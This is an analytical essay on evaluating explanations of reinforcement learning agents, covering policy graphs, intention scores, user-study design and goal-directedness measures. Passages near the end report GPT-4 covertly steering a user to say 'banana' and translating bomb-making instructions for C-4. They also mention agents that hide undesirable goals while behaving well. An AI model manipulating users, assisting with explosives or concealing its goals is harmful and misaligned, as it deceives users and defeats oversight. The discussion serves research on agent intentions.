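Most of the published sample questions begin with "Based on the explanation". In 2022, participants read that robot III rescues victim A when it and one of the other robots detect the victim, then looked at a map and chose whether robot III rescues the victim there. This tests whether the explanation is clear enough to understand and apply. But someone who correctly applied a false rule would presumably still be marked correct. Neither paper states whether its answer key came from the explanations or from running the robots.

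One sample in the longer preprint, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), is even closer to a reading exercise. The new method's explanation lists two tasks that will follow once robot 2 has checked the stairs, and a third that may follow. Participants asked to select all the tasks that could come next can copy all three from the text. The comparison method never lists tasks that may follow, so its readers could not have found the third one there. This probably explains much of the large difference in scores. The difference is evidence that the new explanations contain useful information that people can find, but it doesn't establish that the information is true of the robots.

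The data can't fully answer the question about order. Participants had to decide whether one task must "always" come before another, using the three most frequent plans from 100 episodes, but an arrow shows only what a robot did in one episode. In the largest rescue setting, with nine robots and seven tasks, all 100 episodes gave different diagrams, so three plans would cover 3% of them.

The low score for the unfiltered answers in 2022 is also hard to interpret. If all the questions had the same options as the sample questions, the "when" and "why not" questions were yes-or-no choices and the "what" questions had six options. Random guessing would then score 4 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/6 = 2.3 out of 6 on average, the same as people scored with the unfiltered answers. People may have learned nothing from these answers, or the answers may have helped on some questions and misled on others. A group given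 no explanation would have shown how well people do unaided.

The studies also used small teams. The 2026 answer study had four robots and four tasks. In a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the program's answer to a "when" question contained 153 conditions that may be needed and none that are definitely needed. Such an answer would be of little use, and the user studies don't test answers like it.

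### Opinions and behaviour

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers rely too much on what participants say about explanations. Ratings depend on how the questions are worded and who answers them, and people can like an explanation that doesn't help anybody. Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to measure actionability, which they define as an explanation's ability to change what people do. Boggess and colleagues also reported a measure of actionability, but theirs asked participants whether the explanations helped them know how to answer. The number of questions participants answered correctly would be much closer to what Gyevnar and Towers mean by the term.

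The proposed measures cover two practical uses. In debugging, a developer checks whether an agent behaves as intended or finds out why it failed. In teaming, a person and an agent work together.

| Use | Participant's task | What to measure | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | predict the agent's next action or actions | share correct | can be easy to guess and reveals little about long plans |
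| Debugging | choose the agent's overall goal from a list | share correct | requires several agents trained with different rewards |
| Debugging | predict the next subgoal | share correct | no agreed definition of a subgoal |
| Debugging | find a change in the situation that would change the action | whether the action changes | the smallest change is expensive to compute |
| Teaming | complete a task with the agent | score achieved | a team can do well without any explanation |
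| Teaming | work alongside the agent | how often they block each other or attempt the same job | hard to measure |

The time participants take can supplement any of these measures, but it varies widely for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Gyevnar and Towers illustrate their tasks with a small grid world of farmers, soldiers and skeletons, but don't test the tasks on participants.

Although they name fault investigation as a reason for debugging, none of their tasks requires finding a fault. A direct test would include some faulty agents and ask participants to pick them out. The driving study by Huang and colleagues came close, since people had to decide whether to take control from each of two drivers. In the kitchen, the fault could be HPPO's tendency to stand beside the service tile holding soup when there is an onion on the counter.

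If a participant replaces PPO2 as PPO1's teammate in Overcooked-AI, PPO1 may end up in situations that PPO2 never created, where its explanations will rest on little data. HPPO trained with an imitation of human play, so its graph may transfer better, but the researchers would still need to record HPPO playing with real people first.

Gyevnar and Towers recommend collecting ratings as well, so that researchers can see whether people's confidence matches their performance. Someone who is confident but wrong may do worse than someone who saw no explanation.

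### When the explanation is unfaithful

In *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Rosenfeld (2021) argues that user studies can mislead when an explanation has low fidelity, meaning that it doesn't match how the system really works. Many explanations come from a second, simpler model built after the fact. If users like such an explanation, Rosenfeld suspects confirmation bias, because researchers may have designed the study in a way that confirms its value even though it is poor. He also cites an experiment with 3,800 participants in which more detailed explanations made performance worse.

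He adds a dilemma from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. If the explanation follows a different logic from the system, it is unclear what the study evaluates. If it follows the same logic, one could use the simpler model instead of the opaque one. The first problem applies to policy graphs whenever the graph doesn't match the agent. The second matters less to an outside auditor, who can't replace somebody else's agent however good the graph is.

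Rosenfeld proposes four measures that don't require participants:

- D is the difference in performance between the system and the logic given as its explanation.
- R is the number of rules in the explanation.
- F is the number of features used to build it.
- S is its stability, which one tests by resampling the data slightly and checking how similar the new explanations are.

For R and F, he subtracts a penalty from the performance score. The penalty is λ × (size − c) for sizes above c and 0 otherwise, where λ is the amount deducted for each extra rule or feature and c is the number that a user can handle easily. With λ = 0.005, c = 1 and five rules, the penalty is 0.005 × 4 = 0.02, or two percentage points of accuracy. For S, the penalty is λ × (1 − similarity).

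D is essentially the reward difference between an agent and its surrogate. Rosenfeld writes that two models are equivalent if D is zero, but, as with the traffic light, models can earn equal rewards while behaving differently. R is hard to apply to a policy graph because the explanation could be either the whole graph or the single answer that a person reads. If each node counts as a rule, 201 nodes are enough for a penalty of 1, which cancels a perfect score.

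S would be more useful. HPPO's intention to serve in state 11 was 0.505, just above C = 0.5, so a slightly different set of recordings could easily remove the explanation. Rebuilding the graph from resampled episodes would show how often that happens, and that frequency could be reported to the explainee.

Rosenfeld overstates the case when he says these measures cannot suffer from confirmation bias. The designer still chooses the features, λ and c, and Rosenfeld himself suggests user studies to set the values. The measures also assume that people find fewer rules easier to understand. Rosenfeld's objection about confirmation bias is strongest against ratings and against questions that reward people for repeating the explanation. If researchers instead score participants' predictions against what the agent does, an unfaithful explanation lowers participants' scores.

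### Do goals help more than circumstances?

The case for intention-based answers rests largely on Malle's finding that people usually explain actions by reasons. Gyevnar and Towers also cite a 2025 paper on self-driving cars by Gyevnar and other colleagues. According to its title, people attribute purpose to the vehicles when explaining their behaviour. This evidence concerns the explanations people give and doesn't show whether receiving one helps them predict an agent better.

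Boggess and colleagues (2026) also don't show whether naming subgoals helps people predict an agent's behaviour. Their "what" answers name upcoming tasks, which are much like subgoals, but so do the answers from the method they compare against. A fair comparison would show some people "HPPO intends to serve soup" and others "HPPO interacts when it holds a dish and the soup is ready", then ask both groups the same questions about what HPPO does next.

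### A study of both intention scores

The following design uses that comparison to test the two scores. Subgoal prediction suits this design because the desires in Overcooked-AI already define the subgoals, and a recording shows exactly when the agent fulfils one.

1. Build the graphs from one set of episodes, and fix the desires and a deadline of 20 steps. Use several agents with different scores, such as PPO1 in Simple (15% attributed intention) and in Random 0 (77%).
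2. Choose moments at random from new episodes. Picking interesting moments would spoil the comparison with the attributed intention probability.
3. Show participants the last few steps before each moment. Ask which desire the agent will fulfil first within the deadline, with "none of these" as an option.
4. Count an answer as correct if it matches the recording.

Participants first answer 20 questions without help. They then answer 40 more in one of six groups. One group gets no explanation, which shows how much people improve through practice alone. Another gets an explanation that lists circumstances. Three groups get intentions, with the threshold C set to 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and read "no intention found" when no value reaches it. The last group gets intentions from other, randomly chosen moments, with C = 0.5.

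The published intention values need one change, because HPPO can have a high intention to cook in each of two pots at the same time, but only one can come first. For each desire, the program should count only the paths on which the agent fulfils that desire before any other. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so no more than one desire can exceed 0.5. Testing the published values unchanged would require a separate yes-or-no question about each desire.

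Suppose the results for one agent look like this. The figures are invented, and practice has the same effect in every group.

| C | Moments with an attributed intention | Correct on these without explanation | Correct on these with explanation | Gain over all moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 70% | 85% | 12 points |
| 0.7 | 60% | 80% | 90% | 6 points |
| 0.9 | 40% | 90% | 95% | 2 points |

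The last column is the share of moments multiplied by the improvement, for example 0.80 × 15 = 12. This calculation assumes that "no intention found" doesn't change anybody's answer, which the study would check.

In this example, raising C makes the explanations more reliable but much less useful, because the intentions that pass a high threshold are those that people could already guess. This could well happen in practice, since most intentions seem to be attributed just before the agent fulfils them. For instance, when PPO1 is carrying soup towards the service tile, almost anyone could guess that it intends to serve it.

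For the expected intention, researchers can run the calibration test with the adjusted values and the deadline, then look at how people respond at moments when the explanation is wrong. If the group without explanations gets half of these moments right and the group with explanations gets only 15% right, the second group is trusting the explanations over their own better judgement.

A test of the interpretability metric would check whether people gain more from explanations of agents with higher attributed intention probabilities. If people gain as little with PPO1 in Random 0 as in Simple, the difference between the two probabilities (77% and 15%) doesn't measure how well they can use the explanations. A final block of questions without explanations would show whether participants had learned how the agent behaves or had only been reading the answers from the explanations.

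The study would need more people than the 2026 experiments had. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, detecting a 6-point difference between two groups takes about 16 × (12/6)² = 64 people per group, or 384 across all six groups. The calculation treats each person's total as one observation, which avoids the mistake in the 2022 tests.

Participants would also rate the explanations before learning their own scores. If the group given mismatched intentions rates its explanations as highly for satisfaction and trustworthiness as the group given genuine ones, but predicts the agent less accurately, the ratings measure how plausible an explanation sounds.

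## Whether a well-predicted outcome is a purpose

"HPPO will probably serve soup" is a forecast, while "HPPO is picking up the soup in order to serve it" is a claim about why HPPO acts. People's predictions of an agent, even when perfect, confirm only the forecast, and so does the intention value.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give an example of a well-predicted outcome that is not a purpose. A robotic surgeon removes a brain tumour from a patient who will certainly die without the operation and will probably die with it. If the chance of survival is 10%, an explainee who scored both outcomes by their probability would give survival 0.1 and death 0.9. With a commitment threshold of 0.5, the explainee would conclude that the surgeon intends to kill the patient and does not intend to save them. The definition in *Towards Responsible AI* avoids this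 error by comparing the agent's policy with every other policy it could follow. No policy makes survival more likely, and refusing to operate would make death more likely.

Predictable side effects pose a similar problem. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. The two results are equally predictable, but Bob starts the fire only for the insurance money. Similarly, an agent carrying soup through a kitchen's narrow corridors might hold up its partner every time, and "hold up the partner" would then have as high an intention value as "serve".

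Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues know that their attributions may be formally wrong. In 2024, they argued that the burden of justifying them can be ignored, because people attribute intentions all the time and benefit from it. In their more careful 2025 paper, they acknowledge that some agents may have no explicit intentions, and propose judging an attribution by whether it is useful, reliable and interpretable. This is close to the view of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may credit a system with goals if doing so helps us predict it.

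Some accounts of intention require more than a well-predicted outcome. In *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), Cohen and Levesque require the agent to have chosen a goal and to keep pursuing it until it believes that it has succeeded or that success is impossible. A policy graph records how often an agent persists, but not what it believes, so it can't be used to distinguish a commitment from a habit. Causal accounts are based on what the agent would do if the outcome no longer depended on its action.

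### Two agents with the same policy graph

Suppose a counter divides a kitchen, and onions keep appearing on a shelf on the left. The agent on that side carries every onion to the counter, where its partner collects it for the pot. The designers may have rewarded the agent for supplying its partner with onions or for keeping its own shelf empty. It would behave identically under either reward, because the counter is the only other place to put an onion.

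Recordings of the two agents differ only by chance, and these differences shrink as more episodes are recorded. Their policy graphs therefore have the same action entropy, intention values and likelihood on new episodes, and their surrogates earn the same reward. The explainee can't express the two hypotheses as different desires, because both consist of the nodes where the agent holds an onion within reach of the counter, together with the action "interact".

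Changing the kitchen would separate them:

| Change | Supplier | Tidier |
|---|---|---|
| The partner gets its own box of onions | stops carrying | carries on |
| The left side gets a bin next to the shelf | still uses the counter | uses the bin |

An experimenter should make both changes, because a network trained only in the original kitchen may carry onions to the counter out of habit, whether or not there is a box or a bin. If the experimenter added only the box, this agent would seem to be tidying, and if they added only the bin, it would seem to be supplying onions.

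Someone who shares Dennett's view could reply that the distinction between a well-predicted outcome and a purpose doesn't matter as long as nobody changes the kitchen. That is a fair answer for an auditor who cares only about this kitchen and this partner. But someone who reads that the agent "supplies its partner" and then installs a bin may find that the agent puts the onions in the bin. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the range of circumstances in which an explanation has to hold.

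### What the agent would do if the outcome were guaranteed

Ward and colleagues base their definition of intention on this kind of test. An agent intended to cause an outcome if a different action would have been just as good for the agent had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them, so she intended them to grow.

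Formally, let π be the policy the agent follows, π̂ an alternative, U the agent's utility and Y a set of outcomes. The agent intends the outcomes in Y if, for some alternative,

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed as it would be under π],

and if no smaller set would do. The last condition excludes side effects, which could otherwise be added to Y freely. Y can contain several outcomes because an agent may have several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. The full definition also specifies the circumstances in which each outcome is fixed, so that the agent gets no credit for results that would have happened anyway.

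Say that ten onions appear, each is worth 1 point to either agent, and carrying all ten costs 1 point in effort. These invented numbers give the following utilities:

| Agent | Carries the onions | Idle, partner's onions guaranteed | Idle, empty shelf guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Tidier | 9 | 0 | 10 |

The supplier would rather be idle if its partner were certain to get the onions, so it intends its partner to get them. By the same test, the tidier intends the shelf to be empty. Both also intend each onion to reach the counter, because that is a necessary step towards either goal. The desire "place an onion on the counter" is therefore correct for both agents, although they have different purposes for placing it there.

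Ward and colleagues prove that, under their definition, an agent can only intend outcomes that it believes its decision affects. An earlier causal definition, by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2018), lacks this property. Ward and colleagues give the example of a recommendation algorithm that earns utility while the user is watching. If users sometimes fall asleep with the app running, the older definition implies that the algorithm intends them to fall asleep, although it cannot cause them to.

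#### Inferring it from behaviour

Applying the formula requires the agent's utility and its beliefs about cause and effect, which an outside observer doesn't have. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second, behavioural definition, in which the observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. The two definitions agree if the agent acts optimally after every possible change and abandons its default policy only for a strictly better one. Few trained agents meet these conditions. The behavioural definition is also broad enough to cover anything that adapts, so a thermostat that stops heating when the sun warms the room would count as intending the room to be warm.

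The researchers tested the definition on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, in one case by instructing it to make the user say "banana". When the user asked for breakfast ideas, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user's question already mentioned a banana, GPT-4 agreed that it was a good choice, but when the question mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting. Under the definition, GPT-4 therefore intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple". The researchers reported single exchanges rather than success rates, and judged for themselves whether two replies differed in meaning.

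In the last demonstration, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Applied literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make it. Ward and colleagues offer two other readings. GPT-4 may not have recognised the subject of the text until the user named the explosive, or the mention of C-4 may have changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. On either reading, the added sentence changed more than whether the user knew how to make C-4, which was the outcome it was supposed to guarantee.

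The same could happen in the kitchen. A box of onions beside the partner also changes what the left agent sees, and its unfamiliarity alone might disrupt the agent's behaviour. A box of something useless would serve as a control, as the apple did for the banana.

#### Using policy graphs for the test

A single policy graph can't establish intention in this sense, because it describes one kitchen with one partner. Two graphs could help, one built before the change and one after. The experimenter would compare P(a|s) in matching nodes, for example where the left agent stands at the shelf with empty hands. The discretiser would have to stay the same and leave out the box of onions; otherwise the two graphs would have no nodes in common.

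The Overcooked-AI experiments already include one such change, since PPO2 played with both PPO1 and the random agent. In Random 0, where PPO2 supplies onions and dishes, comparing the two sets of episodes would show whether it behaves differently when its partner hardly uses them. A clear difference in matching nodes would suggest that PPO2 responds to what happens to the items. Finding no difference would mean little, because PPO2 never trained with such a partner. Ward and colleagues' formalism covers only one decision-maker, so it treats the partner's policy as part of the environment, and the experimenter has to make sure that this policy changes only as planned.

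### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, take Dennett's view as their starting point and turn it into a number. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), shows how much better one can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. The calculation has four steps:

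1. Write the goal as a utility function.
2. For every level of success, find the most random policy that achieves it. This gives a family of model agents that pursue the goal with more or less skill and have no other preferences.
3. Choose the model agent that best predicts the real one's actions.
4. Subtract the score for guessing every action with equal probability.

In symbols,

MEG = max over β of E[Σ (log π_β(a|s) − log(1/n))],

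where n is the number of actions, the sum runs over the steps of an episode, and E is the average over the real agent's episodes. The model policy π_β chooses at random if β is 0, and sticks more closely to the best actions as β grows. The best β is the one at which the model agent achieves the goal as well as the real agent does.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse can go left or right, sees where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model agent also does so 80% of the time, and the average log-probability of its predictions is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because negative values of β are allowed. MacDermott and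 colleagues mention that one could give it a negative score instead.

The random baseline gives this metric an advantage over the intention scores, because an agent can't score above 0 for an outcome it doesn't influence, such as the colour of the traffic light in the earlier example. The trivial desire to move also scores low. A model agent that only wants to move has no preferred direction, so even an agent that never stops moving scores at most log₂(6/4) = 0.58 bits per step in Overcooked-AI, out of a possible 2.58.

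#### Results in a grid world

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid in which an agent has to reach a goal in the top right corner without falling off a cliff along the top edge. Wind sometimes pushes the agent towards the cliff. In one experiment, they made the task easier by extending the goal to more squares. They then computed MEG for an optimal agent, once with the true reward and once using a neural network to search for the reward that best predicted the agent's behaviour.

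| Length of the goal in squares | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward falls as the task gets easier, apart from a small rise at the end, because success is weaker evidence of a purpose when many policies would succeed. The score for the best reward the search found hardly changes. The agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a reward for those squares alone predicts its route better than the true reward does. With one goal square, the search scored below the true reward's 37.8, even though the true reward was presumably among its options. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the search can miss the best answer.

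In the other experiment, the agent took random actions some of the time. With 10% random actions, the true reward scored only 2.4, against 26.1 for the best reward found. This is surprisingly low for an agent that mostly plays well, probably because the model agent has to get the same average reward. Random steps off the cliff lower that average sharply, so the best-matching model agent plays much worse everywhere. Something similar could happen with the Overcooked-AI agents, which also mix good play with erratic moves.

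#### MEG on a policy graph

A policy graph contains most of what the calculation needs, and awarding one point for fulfilling a desire within a deadline turns that desire into a utility function. The graph also gives an upper limit on the score before anyone proposes a goal. No model can predict actions better than the actions' own frequencies, so an agent that acts on those frequencies can't score more than log₂ 6 minus its average action entropy per step, for any goal described in terms of the graph's nodes.

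With discretiser D1, the limit is 1.55 bits for PPO1 in Random 0 and almost 0 for the random agent. For HPPO in Unident_s, which never gets into a position to cook or serve, it is 0.72 bits. HPPO's behaviour there has some regularity, then, but the published desires can't explain it. (These limits are calculated from the published entropies and do not appear in the papers.)

The model agent is the difficult part because building it requires knowing what happens after every action, including those the real agent avoids. MacDermott and colleagues therefore require the ability to run other policies in the environment, and state that recordings alone are not enough. A version computed from the graph would be an approximation, accurate only where the agent tried all its options.

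Even an exact calculation wouldn't distinguish the supplier from the tidier, because both hypotheses predict the same trips to the counter in the original kitchen and so get the same score.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

The two onion carriers are an example of a general problem. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, means inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour, but the behaviour always fits more than one reward. If every state earns a reward of zero, all policies are equally good, so this reward is consistent with anything the agent does. Less trivial alternatives are easy to construct. For example, the reward for delivering soup could be changed to add 3 points whenever the agent picks up an onion and subtract 3 whenever it lets one go. If the agent ends every episode with empty hands, these changes cancel out, so its total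 reward and the best policy stay the same.

MEG is designed to ignore some of these differences, such as doubling all the rewards, because they don't change the agent's goal. The other differences do affect the score, so MEG may give the wrong candidate a higher score. In CliffWorld, the agent was optimal for a reward that covered all four goal squares, but a narrower reward scored nearly twice as high.

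MEG also tends to favour intermediate goals. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions are connected to a distant outcome only through a nearer one, the agent scores at least as high for the nearer outcome as for the distant one. An agent should therefore score highly for putting onions on the counter whether that is its final goal or a step towards making soup.

MacDermott and colleagues mention penalising complicated utility functions as a way to exclude absurd goals. This wouldn't help with the onion carriers, because keeping a shelf empty is at least as simple a goal as supplying a partner.

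### Actions the agent did not take

People often want to know why an agent did not do something else. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues wrote in 2024 that policy graphs cannot currently answer such questions, which require a causal model as well as statistics. The statistics don't cover actions that never occur in the recordings, and the frequencies can mislead about actions that do.

Suppose an agent reaches the entrance to a corridor 100 times, and the discretiser records nothing about its partner. The corridor is free 60 times, and the agent steps forward and gets through. The other 40 times, the partner is in the way and the agent waits. In the graph, stepping forward succeeds every time, and waiting looks like a mistake because the graph omits the partner, which the agent saw when it chose. If an experimenter forced the agent to step forward on every visit, it would get through only 60%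 of the time.

Statisticians write the forced version as P(s′|do(a), s), to distinguish it from the observed P(s′|a, s). The two are equal if the predicates include everything that influences both the agent's choice and what happens next. In a cooperative task, the predicates are most likely to omit the partner's position and plans. D3 and D4, which record the partner's direction, would reduce the error in the corridor but might not remove it.

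Anyone with access to the environment can measure the forced version directly. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest in the 2025 paper that a policy could seek out rarely observed actions and states to build such a model. The random agent's recordings already come close, because its choices don't depend on what it sees. They would be most useful for moving around and picking up onions, since the random agent rarely finishes a soup.

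### A coin at the end of the level

An agent's behaviour can also change in situations that the recordings don't cover. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported in 2022 that when they placed the coin elsewhere, the trained agent ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its abilities in the new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

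A policy graph built from the training levels would give "collect the coin" excellent scores, and it would also predict new episodes from those levels well. Ward and colleagues apply their behavioural definition to this case. When the experimenters put the coin directly in front of the agent, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not, on its own, a sufficient reason for its policy. The conclusion is this cautious because the full definition requires checking every combination of outcomes, which isn't feasible.

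Later in 2022, Rohin Shah and colleagues discussed agents that had trained with the coin in many places. These agents collected it wherever it was and no longer headed for the end of the level once they had it, so by Ward and colleagues' definition they did intend to get the coin. This suggests that auditors should choose test episodes that separate outcomes which normally occur together. For example, a few levels with the coin in the middle would be more informative than thousands with the coin on the right.

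HPPO's failure to serve its soup in Random 0 is harder to classify. The onion on the counter was as new to the graph as the moved coin would be, but HPPO didn't pursue another goal with any skill. It may have lost the ability to act sensibly.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises this ambiguity as a general objection to behavioural measures. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* points out that consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than the absence of a goal. Conversely, an agent with an undesirable goal may behave well for as long as that serves it. The proposed remedy combines altered environments and tasks with several goals with probing, which tests what information can be read from a network's internal activity. (*Goal-Directedness is in the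 Eye of the Beholder* (2025) also takes up the subject and cites MEG.)

MacDermott and colleagues had similar plans for MEG, with utility functions that depend on a network's internal states. Probing could in principle distinguish the supplier from the tidier without a new kitchen, for example if only the supplier's network kept track of whether the partner needed onions. But probing requires access to the network, and policy graphs were designed for an auditor who doesn't have it. Such an auditor would have to ask the developer for either the network or a new kitchen with a bin.
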